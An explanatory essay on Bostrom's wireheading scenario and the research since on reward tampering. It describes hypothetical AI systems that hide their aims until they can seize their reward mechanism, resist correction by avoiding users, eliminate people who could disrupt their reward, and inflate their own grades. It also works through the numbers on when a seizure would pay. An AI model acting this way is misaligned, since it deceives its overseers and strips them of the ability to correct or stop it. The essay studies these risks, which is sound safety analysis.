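# Bostrom's wireheading scenario: an AI that seizes its own reward signal

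## The scenario as Bostrom set it out in 2014

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (Oxford University Press, 2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an AI whose only goal is to keep its reward signal, the number it receives as feedback on its behaviour, as high as possible. While the AI is weak, it gets a high signal by doing what its trainers like. Once nobody can stop it, it takes over the mechanism that issues the reward and fixes the signal at its maximum. Bostrom calls this wireheading. He argues that the AI would then put its remaining abilities, and all the matter and energy it could reach, into keeping the signal high and safe, and that humanity would lose its future as a side effect.

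### Rewards, goals and power

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by feedback. The system acts, a person or a program grades the result with a number, and the learning algorithm adjusts the system so that highly graded behaviour becomes more common. The number is only a stand-in for what the trainers want. For example, the owners of a cleaning robot want a clean floor, but the robot receives a 1 or a 0 from a sensor or a person.

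A system acts over many steps, so its objective is usually a sum in which later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much as one received now. Bostrom's "time-discounted integral" is the equivalent of this sum for a continuous signal.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. Much of the argument in Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*, the paper on which chapter 7 of the book is based, depends on this distinction. Bostrom's first thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His second is that agents with very different final goals will still pursue many of the same instrumental ones, including staying in existence, keeping their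 goals unaltered, getting smarter and acquiring resources. He gives the example of tax returns. Hardly anyone has a drive to file one, but people with all sorts of aims do it because trouble with the authorities would get in the way of those aims.

The turning point in Bostrom's scenario comes when the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning so much power over all its rivals, including humans, that nobody can stop it.

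### From rats to learning agents

The word "wireheading" goes back to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the animals press a lever to receive current. The rats kept pressing. In the science-fiction writer Larry Niven's Known Space stories, a wirehead is a person with an implant that stimulates the brain's pleasure centre, and most wireheads die because they stop looking after themselves. Bostrom writes in an endnote that Niven "seems" to have coined the term, and cites a work of 1973. Other accounts trace it to a 1969 novella, "Death by Ecstasy", first published as "The Organleggers".

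The same endnote cites *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), which gives some reason to doubt that a wireheaded AI would waste away like Niven's wireheads. The paper starts from AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a learning agent with unlimited computing power, and adds a "delusion box" between the agent and the world that lets the agent rewrite its observations before they arrive. A reinforcement-learning agent's observations include its reward, a number from 0 to 1, so the agent can program the box to return a reward of 1 at every step.

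Ring and Orseau work out when the agent will use the box. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than P. Leaving it alone is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get a perfect score of 1 in every world without a box. P exceeds this second value once P > 1/(2 − r̄). So an agent that expects to average 0.5 without using the box will be using it by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

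Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls this a precise analogy to the rat and its lever, since in both cases an action raises the reward directly. The analogy is precise only for agents that have a reward signal. Of the three other designs Ring and Orseau tried, the agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs also used the box. The agent built to gain knowledge did not use it consistently, because fake observations would have taught it nothing about the world outside.

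The reinforcement-learning agent differs from Niven's addicts in that it needs to falsify only its reward. It can leave the rest of its input alone and, as Ring and Orseau point out, it keeps its capacity to reason and to receive information from the world. They then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. Under these conditions, the ideal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Ring and Orseau offer this as an "argument" rather than a proof, and it covers only the special case in which the agent's program must be either its original self or a dummy that always takes the same action. The wireheaded agent they describe still has something to protect, and Bostrom adds the question of how much protection it would want.

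Machine-learning researchers now mostly call this behaviour reward tampering, which means changing the process that computes or delivers the reward. It differs from specification gaming, often called reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through an unintended solution without changing that process. In an example from Ring and Orseau, a designer rewards a robot for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, hoping that it will explore, but the robot soon turns in circles instead.

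### Malignant failure modes

Bostrom introduces wireheading as an example in a longer discussion of how AI projects can fail. He writes on pages 119 and 120 that many failures are benign, such as when a project runs out of money or its AI never becomes very capable, and somebody tries again. A malignant failure causes an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of what gave humanity's future its value. Nobody can try again after that, so there can be at most one malignant failure. It also requires a lot of success, because only a project that got most things right could build something powerful enough to do that much damage.

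Bostrom names three malignant failure modes. In perverse instantiation, the AI meets the stated criteria of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In infrastructure profusion, the AI turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal, sacrificing humanity's future. The third is mind crime, which the EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* defines as the mistreatment of morally relevant computational processes.

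Bostrom's first examples of perverse instantiation are simple. Programmers give the AI the goal "make us smile", and it paralyses human faces into permanent grins. They forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, and it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. They try "make us happy", and it puts electrodes into people's pleasure centres. Bostrom grants that a superintelligent machine may well know that nobody meant this (p. 121). But he argues that its final goal is to make people happy as its code defines happiness, so the programmers' intentions matter to it only as a means. For instance, it might act as they intended until it no longer has to.

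In the next case, the AI interferes with itself instead of with people. Programmers give it the goal of avoiding a bad conscience, hoping that guilt will restrain it as it sometimes restrains humans, but the AI removes the part of its own mind that produces guilt. An AI that wireheads similarly satisfies its goal by seizing its own reward signal instead of behaving as its programmers intended.

### The seizure, pages 121 and 122

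The last goal in the series is to maximise the time-discounted integral of the AI's future reward signal. Bostrom grants it one advantage, that programmers can easily write it in code, whereas nobody knows how to do that for "happiness". The perverse instantiation is to short-circuit the reward pathway and "clamp the reward signal to its maximal strength".

Bostrom supposes an AI that wants reward for its own sake and works out what it would do. He does not argue on these pages that reinforcement learning would produce such an AI.

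The people who propose such a goal have a sensible thought in mind. If the AI seeks reward, and its trainers hand out reward for good behaviour, then it will behave well. This works for as long as good behaviour is the AI's best route to reward. An attempt to grab the mechanism might fail, and the trainers would then shut the AI down or alter it, which would cost it all the reward it could have had later. Suppose that it collects 80 per cent of the possible reward by pleasing its trainers, and expects nothing at all after a failed grab. An attempt then pays only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent, and even at 90 per cent it may do better to wait, if it is still growing stronger. Bostrom puts the break at the point where the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, because from then on the attempt cannot fail and the trainers' approval has nothing further to offer. That is a conservative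 place to put it. An AI that earned little by honest work would have reason to gamble earlier. (In chapter 9 he considers cryptographic reward tokens as a way to make the incentive last longer.)

The AI's goal is the same before and after this point. Only its options change, which is why a good record gives the trainers so little information. Bostrom calls this general pattern the treacherous turn and explains it a few pages earlier, in a passage that also circulates separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In his example, an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy gives helpful answers, shows a delightful personality and earns money. It gets better at all this as it gets smarter, until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would serve the goal more fully. If it cannot yet get away with that, it may keep the idea to itself.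 An AI whose goal is to keep its reward signal high would follow the same pattern, except that it would need the sponsor even less.

Bostrom also explains why machines should be more prone to wireheading than animals. A human who wants some inner state, such as contentment, usually has to act in the world to get it. A digital mind with full control of its internal state can set that state directly, so it no longer needs the outside actions that used to lead to it.

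### From seizure to expansion, pages 122 and 123

Bostrom considers whether wireheading might be a benign failure, since an AI that can give itself perfect reward seems to have no further reason to act on the world. Perhaps it would, in a slogan he borrows from the 1960s drug culture, "turn on, tune in, drop out". He answers that this is "not necessarily so", and remarks that even a drug addict takes steps to secure the supply. The argument that follows has five steps.

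1. By assumption, the reward signal is the only thing of final value to the AI. What it maximises is the expected future stream of reward, so reaching the maximum today does not finish the job.
2. Holding the signal at its maximum may take very little of the AI's time or intelligence. Bostrom says that this depends on exactly how the signal is defined. Where it holds, most of the AI's abilities are free for something else.
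3. Since nothing else has final value, the spare capacity should go to the signal as well. More resources could increase its volume, prolong it, or reduce the risk that something will disrupt it.
4. Some use for more resources always remains. The AI could add one more backup system as another layer of defence. If it ran out of ideas for defences, it could build more computing hardware in order to search for better ideas.
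5. So an apparently self-limiting goal leads to "unlimited expansion and resource acquisition", provided that the agent maximises utility and has a decisive strategic advantage.

Volume is the weakest of the three uses in step 3. If the clamp already holds the signal at its maximum, the AI can't gain more volume unless the signal is defined so that the maximum can grow. The argument therefore depends on duration and safety.

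Bostrom gives no formula, but a discounted sum of rewards shows why an agent that has seized its reward signal might keep using resources to protect it. Set the maximum reward at 1 per step, and let p be the chance, at each step, that something ends the signal for good. The expected total is then 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the total is about 91 if p is one in a thousand, 99 if p is one in ten thousand, and 99.99 if p is one in a million, with a limit of 100 as p approaches zero. At these levels of risk, each further tenfold cut in p adds less than the one before, but it always adds something, and an agent whose only goal is reward has no better use for its resources.

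The AI bears humans no ill will and gets no reward from harming them. Bostrom had described their relevance to an AI in a 2012 footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." People can switch machines off or build rival ones, and they live on a planet whose matter the AI could use to build backup systems.

Bostrom's claims get stronger as the passage goes on. He begins by saying that a wireheaded AI would not necessarily be harmless and ends by saying that its goal "entails" unlimited expansion, though he concedes in an endnote that some designs might end up harmlessly incapacitated instead. The first claim is enough to rebut the view that wireheading would make an AI harmless, but the stronger one depends on every step above.

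### Paperclips, the Riemann hypothesis and a finished job

Bostrom describes three failure modes and uses wireheading to illustrate two of them. When the AI clamps its reward signal, that is perverse instantiation, because it satisfies the goal as written but defeats the purpose of the people who wrote it. The AI's later expansion is infrastructure profusion, a term Bostrom introduces on page 123 with the wireheading AI as his first case. Summaries of the chapter tend to connect wireheading with only one of the two. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide from 2014, lists it under perverse instantiation. The legal scholar John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), uses it to explain infrastructure profusion, which he regards as a specific form of perverse instantiation. Danaher's simplification leaves out cases where the AI delivers exactly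 what its programmers asked for but ruins the world by building infrastructure.

In Bostrom's Riemann example, an AI has the final goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computation, and uses up the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. The AI produces the intended answer, which is harmless, and all the harm comes from building the hardware. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

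The better-known paperclip AI runs a factory, has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts first the Earth and then growing parts of the universe into paperclips. Both modes can occur together here, since the factories are infrastructure profusion and the surplus of paperclips is perverse instantiation. But this AI's goal has no limit, whereas a clamped reward signal looks more like a goal that the AI has already met. A closer comparison is the AI that Bostrom discusses next, which has to make at least one million paperclips. He argues that it would continue past one million, because a sensible reasoner never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded, and making more paperclips would slightly reduce its doubt. Asking for exactly one million does not help either, since the AI could keep recounting and reinspecting them and build more computers to check its own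 reasoning.

Bostrom had already made this point in *The Superintelligent Will*, with an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it uses spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification. The returns diminish steeply, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. The wireheading argument has the same form but rests on a more ordinary kind of doubt. The paperclip agent keeps checking because its senses or memory may be wrong about a finished job. The wireheaded AI wants its reward signal to keep running, so there is always a chance that something may go wrong later.

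Bostrom's 2012 paper also rejects as entirely unwarranted a view close to the "drop out" view, that a superintelligence without rivals would want only enough computing power to run its mind "along with some virtual reality". He imagines an agent that cares only about one small volume of space, such as its home planet. Even this agent has reason to harvest the rest of the cosmos for resources to build defences around that region and computers to work out how best to use it. A wireheaded AI guarding the hardware that holds its reward signal is in much the same position.

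Much of the case rests on how few resources an agent needs to expand. Once it can build a probe that copies itself, it can reach a large part of the observable universe by building and launching just one, so even small gains could be enough reason to expand. Discounting the future does not obviously stop this. Bostrom notes that an agent that cares less about the distant future will put little value on resources it gains 100 million years from now, but it will also discount the resources needed to send a probe at that date by the same factor, give or take a constant.

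In 2012 he also stated limits that the two pages from 2014 mostly leave implicit. The agent with 32 paperclips goes on acquiring resources only "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". An agent may find expansion not worthwhile if it lacks the technology to expand efficiently or faces competitors of similar power, particularly if they have already taken the available resources.

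## When a seized reward signal leads to expansion, and when it does not

Suppose the AI wants reward and can take over the mechanism that issues it. The benefit of expanding afterwards depends on how far ahead the AI looks and how safe its signal already is. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, if the risk p of permanently losing the signal falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per step, the signal's discounted value, 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), rises from about 50 to about 91, out of a possible 100.

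An AI with γ = 0.9 gains much less from protecting its signal. With a risk of 0.01, its signal is worth 9.2, and removing the risk altogether raises that only to 10, a gain of 9 per cent. The patient AI gains about 80 per cent just by making its signal ten times safer.

### Security before seizure

The same numbers affect whether the AI should try to seize the signal at all. Suppose cooperation reliably yields a reward of 0.8 per step, worth 80 in total at γ = 0.99, and a failed seizure yields nothing. If a successful seizure is worth 91, an attempt makes sense only when its chance of success is above about 88 per cent. But if the AI can't get the risk of losing the signal below 0.01 per step, even a successful seizure is worth only 50, and the AI should keep cooperating even if nobody could stop it from taking the mechanism. A successful seizure is worth the same as cooperation when the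 risk is about 1 in 400 per step.

An AI like this needs to be able to defend the reward mechanism before seizing it. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), the agent first takes over the world and neutralises every intelligent threat "(read: people)", and can then give itself maximal reward for the rest of its lifetime. If events happen in this order, much of the harm comes before the AI fixes its reward at the maximum, and losing interest in the world afterwards would not undo it.

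The 88 per cent figure assumes that the trainers always deliver the reward. If their rewards could stop with the same probability p as the clamped signal, both options would lose the same proportion of their value and the threshold would fall to 80 per cent. An AI with even less reliable trainers would accept worse odds than that.

### The cost of more protection

Further protection always has some benefit, but Bostrom's argument also requires that benefit to exceed what the AI gives up to get it. Once p is down to one in a million, further protection can add at most about 0.01 to the signal's value at γ = 0.99. If building a probe required the AI to lower its signal from 1 to 0.98 for a single step, it would lose more than it could ever gain. Bostrom avoids this problem by supposing that most of the AI's capacity would otherwise sit idle, so any positive benefit is enough.

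Expansion is still risky even when it uses idle resources. A self-copying probe might malfunction, or a construction project might damage the hardware that holds the signal. With p already at one in a million, a project isn't worth starting if it has more than about a one in ten thousand chance of destroying the signal, even if it would make the signal perfectly safe afterwards. A superintelligence may well be able to build things more safely than that, but "unlimited" expansion requires it to keep the risk low enough to justify each project as the remaining benefit shrinks.

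The length of a step matters too. If a step lasts one second, an AI with γ = 0.99 values a reward an hour from now at less than a trillionth of a reward now. Bostrom's reply to the discounting objection is that the AI discounts the later downsides of expansion along with the later benefits. This works when the downsides and benefits fall close together, but not when the AI has to give up reward today for protection that arrives in ten years. An impatient AI might still expand through a series of projects that each bring a quick benefit, or because it has no other use for its resources.

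The argument also depends on the agent being a maximiser. On pages 124 and 125, Bostrom considers "satisficing" agents, which settle for a good enough result. An AI that accepted any plan worth 95 out of a possible 100 could stop improving its defences at a risk of about 1 in 1,900 per step. Bostrom objects that this rule doesn't guarantee a modest plan, because the first acceptable plan the AI finds might be the one that maximises its chance of success, and the AI would then expand as before. This is a good reason not to rely on satisficing, but it doesn't show that a satisficing AI would probably expand.

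### Safe incapacitation

Finally, expansion requires the AI to keep caring about future reward after the clamp. In endnote 7 (p. 282), Bostrom grants that some reinforcement-learning mechanisms might lead to "a safe incapacitation" when the AI discovers wireheading, but adds that this could easily go wrong for unexpected reasons. The two-sentence note doesn't describe a mechanism that would incapacitate the AI safely.

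Tomasik (2014) suggests that a simple reinforcement learner with no model of the world may not expand. His example is a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb forever. Such systems would "generally just get stuck and accomplish little of importance". Unless a learner gets bored or values each further reward less than the last, it may keep exploiting one source until it dies of exhaustion. The robot doesn't foresee a power cut, so it does nothing to prevent one.

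Tomasik expects AIs with detailed beliefs about the world to spread into space, partly to protect themselves. But he expects most of them not to wirehead, because they would judge any change to their reward code by their existing goals. On his view, which he calls speculative, the systems that do wirehead are mostly too simple to expand. Bostrom's AI both wireheads and expands because its goal is the reward signal itself, so seizing the signal achieves the goal it already had.

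A more capable system might also incapacitate itself if it kept learning after the clamp. Every action would earn a reward of 1, so the learning algorithm would have no basis for favouring one over another, and the system's skills might decay. But an AI that understood its own training could predict this and switch the learning off first.

### Cryptographic reward tokens

To make the trainers' incentives last longer, Bostrom proposes an AI that wants "cryptographic reward tokens" instead of a reward signal, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman (p. 133). The tokens are number sequences that serve as keys to ciphers. The programmers generate the ciphers before they create the AI and build them into its motivation system. They store the keys where they can quickly destroy them if the AI tries to take them, and they hand out keys at a steady rate while it cooperates.

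An AI can overwrite a reward signal in its own memory, but it can't produce a key that serves as a reward token this way. It could still make itself believe that it has one. Bostrom says in an endnote that this should not tempt an AI designed to want the tokens themselves rather than the belief that it has them.

Each token is also worth far less than the one before. The first gives the AI 99 per cent of all the utility it can ever have, the second gives it 99 per cent of what remains, and so on, so the next token is always worth far more than all the later ones together. Bostrom supposes that defecting always carries at least a 2 per cent risk of forfeiting the next token, and cooperating less than 1 per cent. He concludes that the AI would always cooperate. This follows if losing a token ends the supply. If the remaining utility is 1, cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801,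 and defecting is worth at most 0.98.

That is a thin margin, so the first weakness on Bostrom's list is serious. The AI may not trust its operators to deliver its reward. They might change their minds, demand more, fail to notice that it has done its part, or become incapacitated. If the AI puts the combined risk at 3 per cent, cooperation is no longer guaranteed to be better, and seizing the keys may look safer. The scheme also assumes that people can tell whether the AI's work is in their interest. In the endnotes, Bostrom adds that it's hard to create a cipher that a superintelligence couldn't break. The AI might also recover the keys from physical traces in the device that generated the random numbers, or even from the brain of someone who had seen them.

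Bostrom sees one unusual advantage in an AI that wants only a few tokens. It could get them in a computer simulation as well as in the real world, so it has reason to take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation whose operators reward cooperation. It might therefore hold back even if it had the power to take over.

### Removing the motive to seize

Researchers have since tried to design agents with no incentive to take over their reward mechanism. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) starts with a chess program that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one alters its sensors so that they always report a win.

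In Everitt and Hutter's alternative, the agent tries to maximize an unknown utility function and treats reward as evidence about it. This alone doesn't solve the problem, because an agent free to choose any action can tamper with the evidence. They prove that such an agent values actions exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

They therefore restrict what it may do. The agent has one set of beliefs, B, about which reward it will observe in a given state, and another, C, about which reward the state deserves. With honest sensors the two agree. If the chess program rigs its sensors, B makes a reward of 1 almost certain but C does not, because the rigging hasn't turned most board positions into wins. The agent may take an action only if B(r|s) = C(r|s) for every reward r and every state s that could result. Under this rule, the value of an action a reduces to

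Σ B(s|a) C(u) u(s),

summed over states s and candidate utility functions u. The observed reward has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by faking it.

The proof covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify C so that it agrees with B. The proof also deals only with seizure of the reward signal. The agent still maximises a utility function, and if more resources would always help it do so a little better, it has the usual reasons to expand.

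*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, first circulated in 2019) uses cause-and-effect diagrams to analyze the problem. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the program that computes the reward, from tampering with the information that goes into it. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows in the diagram leads from its actions, through that thing, to the reward. Such a path makes the motive possible but not certain.

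The paper's running example is a small grid in which the user wants diamonds but the initial reward function rewards rocks. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the function, or step on squares that change the function directly. An ideal ordinary reinforcement learner changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that judge the future by their current reward function, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber. These agents gain nothing by inflating later rewards. But if such an agent foresees that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, it protects its current one from correction, even if that one is faulty. It avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. In Bostrom's argument, an agent expands to protect its reward, so removing the motive to seize the reward signal is not enough to prevent expansion.

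A variant that plans as if its reward function would never change behaves better. It gathers diamonds as intended, without avoiding the user or touching the payment squares. But it also won't protect its reward function from accidents. The result depends on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices. Without that assumption, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

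This work suggests one way the safe incapacitation described in endnote 7 could happen. Suppose an accident sets the current reward function to give the maximum reward in every state. An agent that judges the future by that function will rate all futures equally and have nothing to defend. Bostrom's AI cares about the reward it will actually receive, so it would still lose something if people later reversed the change.

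### The message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent may come to want the reward signal even if its designers meant it only as information. People send a large reward when something about the world pleases them, and leave the agent to work out what that was. One hypothesis is that the state of the world pleased them, and another is that sending the reward did. The second hypothesis fits every reward the agent ever receives, so no observation can refute it, and it gives the agent a reason to interfere with how its reward is provided.

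The argument applies to an agent that learns its goal and plans in an unknown environment. The agent must be capable enough to think of the second hypothesis, must not start with a strong bias against it, and must be able to test the two against each other without losing much. For catastrophe to follow, the agent's available actions must also make an intervention possible, and the agent must be able to defeat the people who try to stop it.

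*Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the University of Oxford's account of the paper, reports the paper's conclusion that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. This is close to Bostrom's step from spare capacity to resource acquisition, and the same conditions about cost and time horizon apply.

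Cohen and colleagues discuss several approaches that might avoid this outcome and raise concerns about each. A myopic agent looks only a short way ahead, which limits what it would give up now for later protection. A quantilizer picks at random from the better options instead of always taking the best, so it isn't strictly a maximiser. They also discuss imitation learning, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a goal from people's behaviour.

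### A reward with a ceiling

If the total reward has a fixed limit, an agent would seem to have less to gain by seizing it. In November 2026, Metoyer tested this in small grid worlds in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. In the main task, the agent had 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned reward for finishing and for reducing three needs that grew over time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. The reward for reducing needs could total no more than 0.75 per episode, the level of need at the start. Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero.

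Agents with the extra action learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, against 71 of 80 without it. In another task, they learned in 0 of 20 runs, against 20 of 20 without it. Giving up on the goal was not the best policy. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that an agent could use the reset once or twice, still reach the goal, and collect a total reward of at least 1.46. The trained agents in the main task collected about 0.7.

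The agents' choices stayed close to random, and when their needs grew slowly they used the reset less often than a random agent would, so they had not discovered a clever way to maximise reward. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that nearly random behaviour already kept the needs low and that the frequent small rewards obscured the rare reward for reaching the goal. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored performance on the task in all 20 runs, though Metoyer had predicted only 3. With a penalty of 0.01, the agents succeeded in 3 of 20.

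The ceiling in this experiment differs from Bostrom's clamp, which gives his AI up to 1 at every step, so keeping the signal going longer always adds reward. Metoyer's agent earns nothing extra by staying satisfied, but it can still lose reward. If all three needs rose to their maximum and stayed there, its undiscounted total from them would fall from a possible 0.75 to −2.25. A good planner with this reward would therefore have reason to make sure it never lost access to the reset.

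The agents that neglected their task and kept their needs low did so because one standard learning algorithm, with essentially one set of settings, failed to find a better policy. A more capable learner with the same reward would use the reset and carry on to the goal. So although these agents look a little like a case of safe incapacitation, the experiment gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence would become harmless.

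Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, found that models inflated their own grades when those grades set their reward, and that separating the grades from the reward removed the immediate incentive. They warn that a model with enough awareness of its situation might still inflate its grades for other reasons, such as to influence whether its developers deploy it.

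The agents in Metoyer's grids had no way to expand. Nothing could take the reset away, no resources could make it more secure, and every episode ended after a few hundred steps at most. Researchers could add threats, resources and longer episodes to a grid world, then measure how much an agent builds to protect its reset and whether it stops when further protection would lose more reward than it saves. That would test only this trade-off, not how easily a superintelligence could expand in the real world, which is what much of the disagreement is about.

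## How readers and the press have misread the scenario

Many popular versions of the scenario leave out the AI's expansion. The best known is the "Lebowski theorem", named after the film *The Big Lebowski*. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed it in a tongue-in-cheek tweet, writing that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "that is harder than hacking its reward function".

In *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, the blogger Jason Kottke applied Bach's theorem to Bostrom's paperclip AI. He argued that the AI would foresee how hard it is to turn the universe into paperclips, "self-medicate" until it stopped caring about them, and then relax. He ended with an invented reply from Bostrom, borrowed from the film, that this was just Bach's opinion. The theorem was circulating in 2018, but Bostrom had addressed the idea in print four years earlier. He raised the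 possibility that a wireheaded AI would "drop out", and answered that it would still have to protect its supply of reward.

Kottke's version also confuses two kinds of AI. An AI whose final goal is paperclips has reason to refuse the drug, however easy it is to get, because drugging itself into indifference would leave the world with fewer paperclips. The theorem is more plausible for an AI whose final goal is the reward signal. But that AI has reason to make the signal last, so it would still have work to do after hacking it.

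The word "harder" in Bach's version is also misleading, because a maximiser of the kind Bostrom describes doesn't dislike effort. It avoids hard work only when it could use the same resources better elsewhere. Kottke quotes an older version of Bach's idea from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a stupid machine does as it is told, while a clever one compares the task with ways of getting out of it and picks whichever is easier.

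An AI that did dislike effort might behave more as Bach imagines. Once its signal was very safe, even a slight dislike of work would make it stop. But the first improvements in the signal's safety are worth far more than the later ones, and only a very lazy AI would pass them up. If most of the early risk comes from people who can switch the AI off, a mildly lazy AI would still do the work that threatens those people.

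Bostrom grants that some designs might incapacitate themselves safely, so he doesn't rule out Bach's outcome. Bach's theorem is a much stronger claim because it covers every superintelligent AI.

### The theorem taken seriously

Some writers on AI risk have defended the theorem in earnest. Suppose an AI has the goal of making people smile and is clever enough to convert the solar system into tiny smiling faces. They argue that it should prefer to send false pictures to the cameras that count the smiles, or bribe someone to edit its code, because these shortcuts are much easier and faster and seem less risky.

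The usual answer is that an AI that really wants to win chess games would know that it gains nothing by changing the counter that records its wins. Defenders of the theorem reply that this makes alignment look easy, because an AI that can grasp exactly what it means to win at chess should also be able to grasp an instruction not to cause a catastrophe. They find it odd to claim that programmers can robustly give an AI the first goal but not the second.

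This reply has some force against anyone who thinks an AI will automatically end up with the goal its programmers had in mind, but less against Bostrom, whose AI may know exactly what people meant and still pursue something else. The shortcut is also risky for the AI. If it faked its camera feed and then sat still, its operators might notice within days and switch it off. If it first built a second machine to guard the arrangement, that machine could keep running even after the original had stopped doing anything useful.

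An AI that wants future reward gains nothing by tampering with its own forecasts to predict a perfectly safe future instead of protecting its reward signal. It has to use its current forecasts to decide whether to tamper, and by those forecasts, a false belief in safety would not make the signal last any longer.

The theorem has also prompted a warning that moderate progress in safety research could be more dangerous than very little. If AIs tend to tamper with their reward before they become dangerous, wireheading offers some protection, because a system that can already give itself the maximum reward has no need to get smarter. Researchers who stop AIs from tampering might remove that protection. The rock-collecting agent that Everitt and colleagues described, which avoided the user who could have corrected it, shows how this might happen.

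Wireheading is probably a weak safeguard against dangerous AI. A capable AI that wireheads has a reason to defend itself. An incapable one is no use to its builders, who will redesign it to block the easy shortcuts whether or not safety researchers help them. The warning against helping them is strongest for a system that learns to tamper with its reward before it learns to plan far ahead, but even that system might stall harmlessly only until somebody fixed it.

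### The half that goes missing

Even careful summaries of the book can leave readers with something like Bach's AI. In *Superintelligence 12*, the 2014 reading-group guide, Katja Grace explains wireheading as an AI manipulating its reward signal directly, but doesn't mention it under infrastructure profusion. She keeps Bostrom's general point that "apparently self-limiting goals" can lead an AI to build without limit, but instead of his wireheading example she uses an AI that only wants to make ten paperclips and can always check them once more.

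The summary contains no error about wireheading, and members of the group also had the book. But someone who read only the guide would not learn that the AI does anything after it seizes the signal. Grace also suggests that an AI should have less reason to invest in infrastructure if its goal takes few resources to fulfil. A high reward signal may look like such a goal because the AI can reach the maximum with few resources, but keeping it there could come to require many more.

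John Danaher's summary for IEET, from the same year, includes both parts of Bostrom's scenario, in which the AI seizes its reward circuit and then takes control of all available resources. Like Bostrom, Danaher compares the AI to a junkie, but his junkie puts time, effort and ingenuity into getting the next fix. His explanation is incomplete because he says the AI takes resources to maximise its signal, but doesn't explain why it would need them once the signal is at its maximum.

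### Addiction without pleasure

The press has long portrayed a wireheading AI as a drug addict. In 2021 the historian Thomas Moynihan and the researcher Anders Sandberg, both at Oxford, wrote an article on wireheading that several outlets published under different headlines. The Next Web titled it *AIs could become reward junkies*. The Independent chose *Can artificial intelligence become addicted?* and added a line about an AI with a "pleasure lever" forgetting its main purpose. The Conversation introduced the audio version, *Wireheading*, by asking whether people should worry more about AIs "seeking pleasure".

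Moynihan and Sandberg are more careful than this presentation suggests. Near the end they point out that a wireheaded AI, unlike a human addict, need not fall into a stupor. They also correctly report Bostrom's conjecture that it might devote all its abilities to preventing any disruption of its reward.

The rat experiments raise a further problem with describing the scenario in terms of pleasure. Olds and Milner reported that rats pressed a lever 1,920 times an hour to send an electric current into their brains, and Olds and others soon announced that they had found the brain's pleasure centres. Neuroscientists have since suggested that the current may have produced "wanting" without "liking", so even the rats may not have felt pleasure.

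Bostrom's argument doesn't require the AI to feel pleasure or pain, and whether it would feel anything is a separate question. The AI chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward over an unending future, with later rewards discounted. Suppose its programmers replace each reward r, between 0 and 1, with a cost of 1 − r, and have the AI minimise its expected total cost, discounted in the same way. It will make exactly the same choices as before, including building the same backup systems. Maximising reward brings to mind an addict chasing bliss, and minimising cost an animal fleeing pain, but the AI's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either picture.

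Bostrom causes some of the confusion by comparing the AI to a heroin addict and writing of its "craving". The comparison helps to explain why someone who already has a supply would still work to secure it, but it misleads when readers assume that the AI would also become careless or incompetent. The University of Oxford addresses this mistake in its account of the 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, using the example of an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera and becomes "addicted" to the result. The addiction does not impair the agent's judgement, so it still chooses its actions well and might eliminate anyone who could take the photograph away.

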